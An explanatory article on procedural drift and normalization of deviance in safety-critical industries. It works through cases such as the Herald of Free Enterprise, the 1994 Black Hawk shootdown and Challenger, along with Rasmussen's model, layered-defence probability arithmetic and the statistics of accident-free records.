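# Procedural Drift and Accumulated Shortcuts in Safety-Critical Engineering

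## What is procedural drift, and how does it differ from error?

Procedural drift is the gradual movement of everyday practice away from the written or designed way of doing a job, without anyone deciding to abandon it. Researchers have described it in aviation, spaceflight, offshore oil and the armed forces, where work done badly can kill people and organisations rely on procedures to prevent this.

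Operators at a gas plant must carry out a ten-minute check before they start a compressor. They inspect the valves and the oil, test the gas detector and the emergency stop, and sign a sheet. One morning a delivery is running late. The operator on duty has never known the detector or the emergency stop to fail, so he skips both tests, signs the sheet and starts the compressor, which runs normally. He does the same on the next busy morning, and later on quiet ones. His colleagues start skipping the tests too. A year later, one of them teaches a newcomer a four-minute check, although management has not changed the written procedure.

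Each test the operator left out was a shortcut, meaning a step that someone skips, shortens or replaces to save time, effort or money. Shortcuts become drift when people keep using them and others adopt them. Baron (2018), writing about aircraft maintenance in *Procedural Drift*, uses "drift" for the whole continuum between textbook compliance and the way people actually perform a procedure. He also treats drift and noncompliance as the same thing, but they are worth separating. An inspector who watched one four-minute check could see that the crew was not following the procedure, but would need to know how the crew did the check a year earlier to tell whether they had drifted.

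Drift also occurs without a decision to change the procedure. If the plant's managers had studied the two tests, judged them unnecessary and rewritten the procedure, the daily work would have changed just as much, but openly and with someone answerable for it. The course notes *Rasmussen and practical drift* also distinguish drift from a deliberate strategy of small steps. In that strategy, someone chooses the end state in advance and breaks up the change so that opponents will not notice, whereas nobody at the compressor had an end state in mind.

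### Errors, violations, sabotage and design faults

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides human failures into errors and violations. Errors include slips, such as pressing the wrong button, and lapses, such as forgetting a step. They also include mistakes, where someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, usually by well-meaning people who want to get the job done efficiently.

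An operator who reaches for the emergency stop and presses the lamp switch beside it has made a slip, which nobody copies. The operator who shortened the check on the late morning committed a violation, but there would have been no drift if he had gone back to the full check the next day. A single violation can still do harm. In Baron's example, a mechanic used an unapproved tool in 2007 to start the engine of an American Airlines MD-82 at the gate. The tool damaged the starting mechanism, the engine caught fire in flight, and the crew turned back and landed without injuries.

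Sabotage is also deliberate, but the saboteur intends the damage. *Human factors*, by Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, excludes sabotage from human error because the saboteur's plan achieves its intended result.

A design fault exists before anyone starts work. If the compressor's designers had made its casing too thin, the operators could do the full check every day and still be in danger. Real accidents can combine an existing fault with a missed check. In 2003 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed shortly after take-off on its first flight after a repair, killing both pilots. As Baron recounts, a drawing in the maintenance manual showed part of the elevator trim system wrongly, so a mechanic who worked from it would reverse the action of the control. A functional check would have caught the reversal, but nobody did one.

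Drift is hard to classify because the same omission changes category over time. The first skipped test at the compressor was a one-off violation. Once the whole crew skips it, it is what Baron calls a routine violation, which people justify by saying everyone else does it. The newcomer doesn't know she is breaking a rule, so under the HSE's definitions she is making a mistake. The HSE warns that people often misread mistakes caused by poor training as violations. Disciplining her would not change how the crew trains people.

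In the book chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason described how breaking a rule out of necessity becomes a habit. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together, but every year some did and were killed between the buffers. On some wagons, the coupling shackle was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met. The only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them. Reason observed that once people have had to break a rule, they often find that doing so makes the work easier, and they keep doing it.

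In many industries with extensive rulebooks, workers also write such habits down in their own accounts of how to do a job, which they call "black books" and hand to new members of the group. Reason cites a survey at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, where 56 per cent of the operators and 51 per cent of the managers worked from such unofficial accounts. The survey covered only one plant, and the figures reached him as a personal communication, but the managers' share suggests that supervisors may know that two versions of a procedure exist.

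### Why procedures never cover the whole job

Hazardous industries rely on procedures because they cannot let each worker learn by trial and error. A good procedure records what others learned, sometimes from fatal accidents, and lets people who have never met do a task the same way. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen traced where procedures come from: legislators set priorities, authorities and industry bodies turn the law into rules, companies fit the rules to their own equipment, and engineers write the operating steps. He found that people at every level add detail that those above them could not have known.

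After an accident, procedure writers usually add a prohibition. Reason pointed out that the range of permitted actions therefore shrinks as a technology matures, while the range of actions workers need to finish the job on time may not shrink at all. At some point, workers can no longer finish on time using only permitted actions, as happened to the shunters.

Rasmussen argued that people who write instructions cannot foresee every local circumstance, and that they often write for a single task while the worker has several going at once. He concluded that in practice people never follow rules to the letter. As evidence, he noted that civil servants who want to bring their office to a halt do so by working to rule.

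Following a procedure is occasionally dangerous. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure required workers to gather in the accommodation area near the top, in the path of a fireball that erupted more than an hour after the first explosion. Reason writes that most of those who complied died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction, went down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat.

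Safety researchers call the job as procedures describe it *work as imagined*, and the job as people carry it out *work as done*. French-speaking ergonomists were the first to take up this contrast, and by 1955 Ombredane and Faverge were distinguishing *travail prescrit*, the prescribed work, from *travail réalisé*, the work people did. Some gap exists from the first day of any procedure, and part of it is useful because it includes the adjustments that make an incomplete instruction usable. Drift is the change in that gap over time. At the compressor, the gap grew until a manager who read the binder would picture a job that nobody did any more.

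### Layers of protection and hidden weaknesses

The missing tests caused no accident that year, partly because plants use defence in depth, which means having several protective layers so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, listed engineered layers, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns; layers that depend on people, such as control-room operators; and layers of procedure and administration. He compared them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

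If an emergency stop fails, a crew that runs the full check will find the fault the next morning, but a crew that runs a shortened check without that test will not. The failed switch then becomes a latent condition, a weakness that goes unnoticed until other events expose it. Reason traced latent conditions to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, often made years before an accident. He used the term active failures for unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, which usually have short-lived effects. Drift doesn't fit neatly into either category, because skipping a test is a front-line act, but if a crew skips it for a year, the resulting gap in the defences can last as long as one left by a designer.

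A near miss is an event that could have ended in an accident but did not, partly by chance. Reason counted near misses among the evidence that shows an organisation how close it is to an accident before one happens, but people have to recognise them first. NOPSEMA's *Risk migration* (2021) describes an offshore campaign to close off wells in which the planners had assumed that little gas remained, but far more came up. The crew vented it through lines close to the engine-room air intakes, and drilling reports showed the same venting arrangements in use on at least four wells over two months. Nothing ignited and no one was harmed. No one notified NOPSEMA, the regulator, of a dangerous occurrence, but its inspectors noticed the venting in a daily drilling report and stepped in. NOPSEMA thought that the companies might otherwise have judged the campaign a success and commended the crew's solution.

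Production pressure, the pressure to deliver more, sooner or at lower cost, is easy to see in the case. Staff who checked the hired equipment knew that some safety-critical items lacked the required inspections and tests, and they granted a dispensation to avoid delay. NOPSEMA suggests similar motives for the decision to carry on venting, but only as a possible explanation. People seldom need an order to feel such pressure. Vaughan (1997) wrote in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that nobody had to tell the space shuttle's engineers at NASA that the schedule was important.

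### Normalization of deviance and practical drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalization of deviance in her work on NASA's decisions before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. It describes the process by which a group comes to treat a known departure from expected performance as acceptable. In her account, people first take evidence as a signal of danger, then analyse it, and then officially reinterpret it as normal.

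Snook's *Friendly Fire* introduced the term "practical drift" for a change in what people do, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook used it to explain how American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard.

The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. The newcomer at the compressor departs from the procedure without ever having judged a departure acceptable. A different crew might do the full check every day on a machine whose bearing starts to run hotter than its designers predicted. Engineers investigate, find an explanation, record the new temperature as acceptable and sign the form. A month later the bearing is hotter again, and they compare it with the temperature they last approved. Nobody has skipped a step, but the temperature the group considers safe has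 risen.

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, because the official investigation of Challenger listed rule violations. Thirteen months into the project, she examined three of the most controversial ones and discovered that the actions had complied fully with NASA's rules, as she recalled in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She came to see conformity in what others had considered deviance.

Popular accounts tend to miss this point. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* presents the deviations as departures from safety protocols, and Baron links the phrase to mechanics who skip an inspection because the part "never leaks". Mechanics do skip inspections, but that is closer to practical drift.

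Practice can also drift without breaking any rules. Rasmussen noted that every work situation leaves people some freedom over how and when they act. If a compressor procedure tells operators only to check the oil pressure, one may wait for the gauge to settle and another may glance at it in passing. Over a year the whole crew could go from waiting to glancing without violating the procedure, so an audit that counted violations would miss the change. Snook's definition, taken strictly, would not cover this change because practice still matches the written procedure. The wider sense of procedural drift does cover it, since the crew no longer does what the designers of the check intended.

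The literature behind these terms grew over about three decades. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Barry Turner described an incubation period before a disaster, in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, traced the danger to the structure of systems whose parts interact in complex ways and pass failures on quickly. Vaughan's book on the Challenger launch decision followed in 1996, and a year later Rasmussen proposed a general model in which cost pressure and the wish to save effort push organisations towards accidents. Snook's study of the helicopters came out in 2000. Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) took its title from a phrase he had used years before in the paper *Why we need new accident models*. Dekker argued there that drift makes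 up much of the risk that remains in very safe aerospace systems, and that models built around the failings of operators and their organisations struggle to represent it.

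## Why do shortcuts build up in well-defended systems?

Every morning, the operators at the gas plant had a reason to shorten the compressor check, because the short version saved them six minutes. The full check protected against events that almost never happened, so they rarely had a reason to do it.

In his 1997 model, Rasmussen explained how many small choices of this kind can move an organisation towards an accident without anyone choosing to run it dangerously. He was dissatisfied with explanations that stopped at human error. He argued that because people everywhere adapt their instructions, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice, but punishing that person tells them little about how to design a better system.

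### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. If work crosses the boundary of economic failure, the company loses too much money to carry on. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, people lose control of the work, and there may be an accident if they cannot get back across the boundary in time.

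Inside that space, people use the freedom their instructions leave them and do the job a little differently when a tool is missing or a delivery is late. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

Random variations in how people work would not move practice in any particular direction on their own. But managers want the work done more cheaply, which moves it away from economic failure, and workers look for the easiest way to do it, which moves it away from overload. People therefore tend to keep the variations that save money or effort and drop the others. The operator who first skipped the gas detector test made one of many small changes, and he had no reason to reverse it because it saved time. Repeated often enough, such changes move the work towards the limit of safe operation, the one boundary that neither managers nor workers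 are trying to get away from.

Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction by persuading people to treat a line some way short of the real boundary as the limit. The gap between the two is the margin for error. Rasmussen thought campaigns could maintain that margin only while they lasted, because the pressure they oppose is constant. For example, a plant that holds a safety week in March still has production targets to meet during the rest of the year.

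People also get much less information about the third boundary than about the other two. Accountants can see losses coming, and workers know when they are exhausted, but a crew may not find out where the limit of safe operation lies until it has an accident. In *Going solid*, a 2005 paper on hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen therefore drew a second line just inside the accident boundary to represent the margin. A near miss crosses this line without reaching the boundary. If nothing bad follows, the organisation may decide that the new position is acceptable and move the line closer to the boundary.

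The model's axes have no units, so a manager cannot use it to measure how far a plant is from the third boundary or how fast the plant is moving. Rasmussen wrote only that migration was "very likely" under strong pressure, and he supported the claim mainly with analyses of accidents.

### How separate decisions sank a ferry

One of those accidents involved the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. It took in water and capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. Rasmussen drew a tree of the earlier decisions behind the accident, covering ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the operation of the vessel. An account confined to the ship would concentrate on the crew members who should have closed or checked the doors.

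Several of the decisions made the ship less stable. The shipyard had added equipment, which added weight, truck companies routinely sent overweight loads, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers had also transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to change its docking procedure because the berth differed from the one at Calais. Rasmussen also cited the managers' standing orders, the time pressure they created, the captain's planning, and the crew's working patterns, which included unsafe rules of thumb.

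Most of these choices made sense to the people making them, who were trying to keep costs down in their own part of the business. Passenger ticket sellers had no reason to think about the berth at Zeebrugge, and ship schedulers had no reason to weigh trucks. Yet the danger of each decision depended on the others, since a ship that has already lost stability can tolerate less water on its car deck. Rasmussen concluded that nobody making these daily decisions could have judged the state of the ship's defences as a whole. He also thought that preventing the final slip would only have postponed the accident, because some other ordinary variation would have set it off later.

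He made the same claim about the chemical plant disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. He wrote that court reports showed organisations had migrated towards these accidents under pressure to cut costs in a competitive environment, and that the accidents were not coincidences of independent failures. Chernobyl fits that description badly, since the Soviet state ran the power station and it had no competitors. It did have production targets, so the argument may still hold if "competitive" is replaced with a broader term. All four cases are disasters, so they can't show how many organisations under similar pressure never had one.

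### What happens to the odds when a layer goes

The core of Rasmussen's argument about defence in depth is that breaching one of several layers has no immediate, visible effect, so where pressure to cut costs dominates, the layers are likely to decay one after another. For example, if someone removes a machine's only guard, somebody soon gets hurt, but removing one of three guards has no such immediate result because the other two are still in place.

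Some invented numbers show how large the hidden loss can be. Suppose that fifty times a year the pressure in a pipe surges high enough to burst it unless something intervenes. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. A control valve should close. If it doesn't, an alarm should bring an operator to shut the line down, and if that fails too, a relief valve should let the gas out safely. Each of the three fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, meaning that one makes another no more likely. The chance that all three fail together is

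1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000.

At fifty demands a year, the plant can expect to wait 20,000 years for a burst pipe.

Now suppose that the control valve keeps closing when it shouldn't and interrupting production, so someone bypasses it. The control room has also lost a member of staff, and the operators who remain miss the alarm once in ten times. The relief valve works as well as ever. The chance of a burst becomes

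1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,

and the expected wait falls to 20 years. The plant is a thousand times more dangerous than its designers intended, but in any one year it still has about a 95 per cent chance of no accident at all. Operators who judged by accidents would see nothing change, and they might well take the quiet years as proof that the valve had been unnecessary.

They could find evidence elsewhere, in how often the relief valve opens. In the original plant, both earlier layers would fail together about once in 200 years, so the valve would hardly ever have to open. In the altered plant it opens about five times a year. This will alarm people only if someone records the openings and they see them as warnings rather than as successes for the valve.

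The calculation so far assumes that the layers fail independently, but production pressure affects them all at once. Suppose nobody bypasses anything, but one day in twenty is a rush. On those days each layer fails once in ten demands, because staff have put off repairing the control valve, the operator is busy with something else, and the relief valve is still waiting for its inspection. On ordinary days each layer fails about once in 190 demands. The average for each layer is still one failure in 100, so an engineer who tested the layers one at a time would find them as reliable as the designers promised. But the chance that all three fail together is about 1 in 20,000, fifty times the original figure, and nearly all of that risk falls on the rushed days.

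Whenever the same pressure weakens every layer at once, multiplying the layers' average failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail together. The size of the error depends on how often the pressure occurs and how much it weakens each layer. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, budget cuts and tight schedules make holes in several slices at once, so the holes line up more often than they would by chance.

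### From the rulebook to the shootdown

Practice can drift even without commercial pressure. The ferry belonged to a company that had to make money, but practice also drifted among the American forces over northern Iraq, which did not. Snook used their case to work out how organisations come to depart from procedures they once followed.

Since 1991, a coalition had kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. Each day, fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane monitored the traffic from over Turkey, and Army helicopters carried officials to towns and villages in the zone. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, quotes the most senior US military officer as saying that the operation had until then gone more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flight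 hours without a major accident.

On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawk helicopters were already in the zone when two F-15 fighters arrived to search it. The AWACS crew knew about the helicopters, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown aircraft on their radar, and nobody told them these might be friendly. Their electronic queries brought no consistent friendly reply. Each pilot then flew past once, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot one down. His wingman had not positively identified them either, but didn't say so and shot down the other. An official familiar with the investigations counted over 130 separate mistakes.

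Snook's explanation is based on how closely the parts of an organisation depend on one another. In a loosely coupled system, trouble in one part has little effect elsewhere. Cook and Rasmussen gave the example of older hospitals, which could absorb a short surge in demand. In a tightly coupled system, what one unit does immediately affects the next. Leemann's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (2011) summarises the four stages that Snook based on this distinction: designed, engineered, applied and failed.

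In the designed stage, planners write rules for the worst case, assuming that units will depend closely on each other and that everyone will follow the rules. Commanders in Iraq wrote cautious rules of engagement so that any confrontation would go slowly enough for someone to check what was happening.

In the engineered stage, the rules take effect and people follow them. But the worst case seldom arises. Over Iraq, the helicopters flew low and usually stayed near the edge of the zone, while the F-15s flew high, so the two had little to do with each other day to day. Rules written for aircraft that depended closely on each other began to look like unnecessary work.

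In the applied stage, people fit their work to the conditions they actually meet. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes one such adjustment aboard the AWACS. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another was supposed to take over once they entered it, but the crews skipped this handover for helicopters. Leveson and her co-authors think the habit probably developed because helicopters spent so little time inside the zone that handing them over and back again seemed inefficient. The arrangement appeared safe as long as the helicopters stayed near the edge of the zone.

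Snook noticed that people at this stage adapt their own work while assuming that everyone outside their group still follows the written procedures. The task force commander, for example, believed that every squadron received the helicopters' flight times, because he saw them in the daily briefings of an F-16 squadron he regularly flew with. That squadron had the times only because its head had made a special effort to get them, since his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron, whose pilots did not fly low, had never asked for them.

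The failed stage begins when a rare event makes the units depend on each other again. That morning the Black Hawks were flying to Irbil, deep inside the zone. The controller still responsible for them thought they were near the edge, and the controller in charge of the zone had never taken over responsibility for them. The F-15 pilots needed an immediate warning from the AWACS, but local habits that had caused no trouble separately now left nobody in a position to give it.

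The commanders had foreseen that practice in the zone would move away from what crews learned in training, so they sent experienced staff on each new AWACS crew's first flight to explain how things were really done. According to Leveson and colleagues, one of these advisers was taking a break in the galley during the events of that day, and another had gone to the rest area to read and nap. A single flight can't show whether this was usual, but the advisers whom the commanders had assigned to guard against drift were absent when the crew needed them.

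After a failure the cycle starts again, because the organisation writes new rules. Snook warned that the tighter the rules, the more room practice has to drift from them. The US military took hundreds of corrective actions after the shootdown. Some relied on people continuing to follow a procedure, such as putting helicopter flight times on the daily order for all aircraft. Others, including new radios for the helicopters and white stripes on their rotor blades, would keep working whatever habits the crews developed.

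Drift explains only part of the accident. Commanders had officially allowed the helicopters to enter the zone ahead of the fighters, and the failure was in not telling the F-15 pilots. The two services' radios were also largely incompatible. The pilots broke a rule they knew that required them to report an unidentified aircraft to the senior officer on the AWACS. GAO found that the operation's director had reminded fighter pilots of this rule about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception. Officials blamed the lapse on poor discipline among the F-15 pilots, and one thought rivalry with the F-16 pilots might have made them hurry.

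Even the missing handover fits Snook's definition awkwardly, because Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had ever written a procedure for handing over helicopters. Snook attributed the missing handover that day to a broken computer terminal, which had hindered communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues disagreed, replying that controllers normally kept the helicopters to themselves even when they sat side by side in their usual places. If they are right, the habit mattered more than Snook thought, although it had filled a gap in the rules.

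The stages are still a description based largely on one case. Twenty years after the shootdown, Bisbey (2014) reviewed the literature for an undergraduate thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, and found no direct empirical research on practical drift. Researchers had learned what they knew about it by studying past accidents.

### Violations that everyone tolerates

In these accounts, people fail to see the loss of protection. The French safety researcher René Amalberti and his colleagues drew attention to departures that people see and tolerate. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) restates the idea for hospitals. Managers often regard small deviations from procedure as a benefit because the work gets done. Amalberti's group called the resulting state "borderline tolerated conditions of use". Most deviations pass without comment, but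 occasionally several coincide and seriously harm a patient.

Staff may return to the standard if the pressure eases, but if it continues, the workaround becomes routine, as it did at the compressor. Under severe pressure, practice can move into what Amalberti's group called the "forbidden space", where people plainly violate the normal limits of acceptable work.

The group drew mostly on well-resourced industries and hospitals, where few would expect anyone to work in the forbidden space permanently. English and Vincent argue that many hospitals in poorer countries do work there permanently. They describe five zones, with examples from newborn units. In the second, staff reuse single-use equipment after cleaning it carefully. In the third, they miss scheduled measurements on severely ill babies. In the fourth, they give treatment without properly checking who the patient is. By the fifth,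 babies share incubators, and doctors or nurses review them only after they get worse.

English and Vincent object to the word "forbidden". A nurse with far too many patients cannot follow every procedure and has to choose the omission least likely to hurt someone. They argue that the health system creates and tolerates this risk, so blaming staff is unfair and useless. Their zones are illustrations in an opinion article, and they did not measure how much harm occurs in each. But their argument corrects a possible misreading of Rasmussen, whose phrase "least effort" can make shortcuts sound like a search for comfort. A crew already at the workload boundary may be unable to complete the full procedure.

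### When the protectors drift too

Dekker adopted Rasmussen's idea of migration towards the edge but paid more attention to the organisations that are supposed to stop it. His main example was Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000 after a screw-and-nut assembly in the tail's trim system failed. Dekker pointed out that maintenance committees, working groups, the manufacturer and the regulator were all meant to protect the aircraft from a single failure of this kind. In his account, their decisions and approvals, each reasonable at the time, contributed to a failure that looked like the result of poor maintenance alone.

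An airline's maintenance and its regulator's approval are not independent layers of defense if the regulator approves each small change because the airline had a good record under the previous one. The two will then tend to go wrong together, though a designer may count them as separate. Adding another committee that relies on the same record would do little to help.

Dekker also insisted that drift consists of normal people doing normal work in organisations that look normal from outside. That would explain why insiders so rarely stop drift, but it makes the idea hard to test, because organisations that never have an accident adapt their procedures too.

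### A simulation of the drift

Some researchers have turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer model because an organisation can't rerun its own history under different pressures. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) simulates a shipping company with managers ashore and crews at sea. It extends an earlier model by Morrison and Wears, which had merged economic failure and workload into a single boundary. The new model makes workload a separate influence again, so that pressure for efficiency gives the crew more to do, and overworked crews take more shortcuts.

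The model reduces safety to a single scale on which higher is safer. Pressure for safety pushes the company's operating point up and pressure for efficiency pushes it down. Day-to-day practice also strays below the operating point, and an accident happens when it strays past the safety boundary. Nobody in the model knows where that boundary is, so the company works with an estimated margin above it. When practice dips below the margin, the company at first reacts with more pressure for safety. But if there was no accident, it also lowers the margin. The next dip then provokes a weaker reaction, which lets the operating point sink further. Expectations of efficiency rise similarly, as the company gets used to operating less safely without an accident.

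The researchers compared two simulated versions of the company. In one, the managers ashore did not see the extra shortcuts that overworked crews were taking. In the other, the managers saw these shortcuts and took them into account when deciding how hard to press for safety or efficiency. The researchers ran each version 100 times for each simulation length.

| Simulated period | Average accidents, shortcuts hidden from managers | Average accidents, shortcuts known to managers |
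| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 |

Over the longer periods, there were about 41 per cent fewer accidents when managers knew about the shortcuts. Accidents also became more frequent with time. When managers did not know, the average rose from 0.40 accidents a year in the one-year runs to 0.87 in the fifteen-year runs, as one would expect if the company starts in balance and its margin then shrinks.

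Nizar and colleagues did not test the model against data from real ships. They chose its values on theoretical grounds, gave them no physical units, and checked only the model's construction and its behaviour in extreme scenarios, so the result of thirteen accidents in fifteen years is not a forecast for any fleet. The simulation also cannot show that shipping companies drift, because the researchers wrote the falling margin into its rules. It shows that Rasmussen's verbal account is consistent enough to run as a simulation, and that under its assumptions managers make worse decisions when crews hide their shortcuts. The 41 per cent figure also depends on the generous assumption that managers who learn about the shortcuts always act on what they know.

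## What does a run of uneventful operations prove?

After a year of four-minute checks, the operators at the gas plant had started the compressor on about 250 mornings without incident. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much danger such a record rules out, and it is usually less than people expect.

Suppose that every start carries the same chance of an accident, *p*, and that one start has no effect on the next. The chance of one safe start is 1 − p, and the chance of n safe starts in a row is (1 − p)^n. A clean record can never show that p is zero, but a high p would make a long clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce the record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

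(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the Rule of Three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact formula is better.

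For 250 starts the limit is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent per start, which would mean an average of three accidents a year. The clean year therefore rules out only accident rates higher than that. Likewise, a clean record of any length rules out only rates that would average more than three accidents over the same period.

### Twenty-four successful flights

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. With n = 24, the exact formula gives an upper limit on the risk of about 12 per cent per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. Smaller risks are also consistent with this record. If the true risk had been 1 in 25, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.96^24, or about 38 per cent.

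The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely they thought a disaster was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

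| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |

The engineers' and managers' risk estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, yet the 24 successful flights were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. NASA would have needed about 300,000 successful flights to support the managers' estimate with its flight record alone.

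The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of those flights were early ones of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket, and a little under 1 in 100 was possible with special care. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

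He found a similar spread for the shuttle's main engines. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The engineers disagreed among themselves, but they all thought failure far more likely than the managers did.

NASA later concluded that even 1 in 100 had been optimistic. Its analysts applied a detailed risk model from the end of the programme to the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. According to a collectSPACE news report, they estimated the risk at 1 in 10 for the 16 flights up to and including Challenger. The analysts knew about both shuttle accidents, so nobody could have produced this number in 1985. If the estimate is right, NASA was lucky to get through 24 flights.

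Twenty-four of the space shuttle's first 25 flights succeeded. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) nevertheless found that the risk had not fallen appreciably over those flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources.

### When the next trial is different

The formula assumes that all the trials are alike, including the next one. NASA had launched the shuttle successfully 24 times before Challenger's final launch, but the coldest of those launches was at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for Challenger's was 31°F (−1°C).

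The cold mattered because of the O-rings, rubber rings that sealed the joints between the segments of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. The evening before the launch, people from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed whether cold made the damage worse. Their graph of damaged rings against temperature was roughly U-shaped, with damage on both cool and warm days. Cherry explains in *Challenger* that the group concluded the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect, although some still wanted to wait for warmer weather.

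The graph left out every flight without damage because people thought those flights contributed no information. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights with O-ring data. The 16 undamaged flights all launched at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. Damage occurred on all four flights below 65°F and on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. The uneventful flights were useful evidence, but only to someone who compared their launch conditions with those of the damaged flights.

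Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, published a fuller analysis in 1989. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, here temperature. From the data on the 23 earlier launches, they estimated that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F (16°C) would have cut it to about 2 per cent. The estimate for the cold launch can exceed the 12 per cent limit from the 24 successes because that limit applied only to launches like the earlier ones.

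A similar calculation by the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* gives a sense of how this works. If p is the chance that hot gas erodes the main ring in a joint, and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t.

This makes p about 3 per cent at 70°F, 33 per cent at 53°F and 95 per cent at 31°F. In the earlier flights, gas had blown past the main ring in about 29 per cent of the joints with erosion. Multiplying 95 per cent by 29 per cent gives a 28 per cent chance that the main ring in any one joint would fail in this way at 31°F.

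Each joint also had a backup ring. The calculation was supposed to make up for missing failure data, but its last step needed a failure rate for the backup rings, and none had ever failed. The council used engineering evidence about how the joint behaved instead.

The cold-weather figures depend on extending a curve 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The council's 90 per cent interval for erosion at 31°F ran from 50 per cent to 100 per cent, and it offered the analysis only to illustrate a method. The statisticians also knew to examine temperature because the commission had already identified the cold as important. But engineers had raised concerns about the temperature before the launch, and the statisticians used only data that existed at the time.

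Conditions can also change without anyone meaning to take a risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes how NASA, to comply with a directive, stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 per cent. Before the change, NASA had flown dozens of successful missions since Challenger, all with foam applied the old way.

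Drift also makes a
 past record less relevant to current operations, since each shortcut changes the conditions slightly. A manager who counts ten years of safe operation at the gas plant is combining years when the check took ten minutes with years when it took four, and only the later years test the plant as it runs now.

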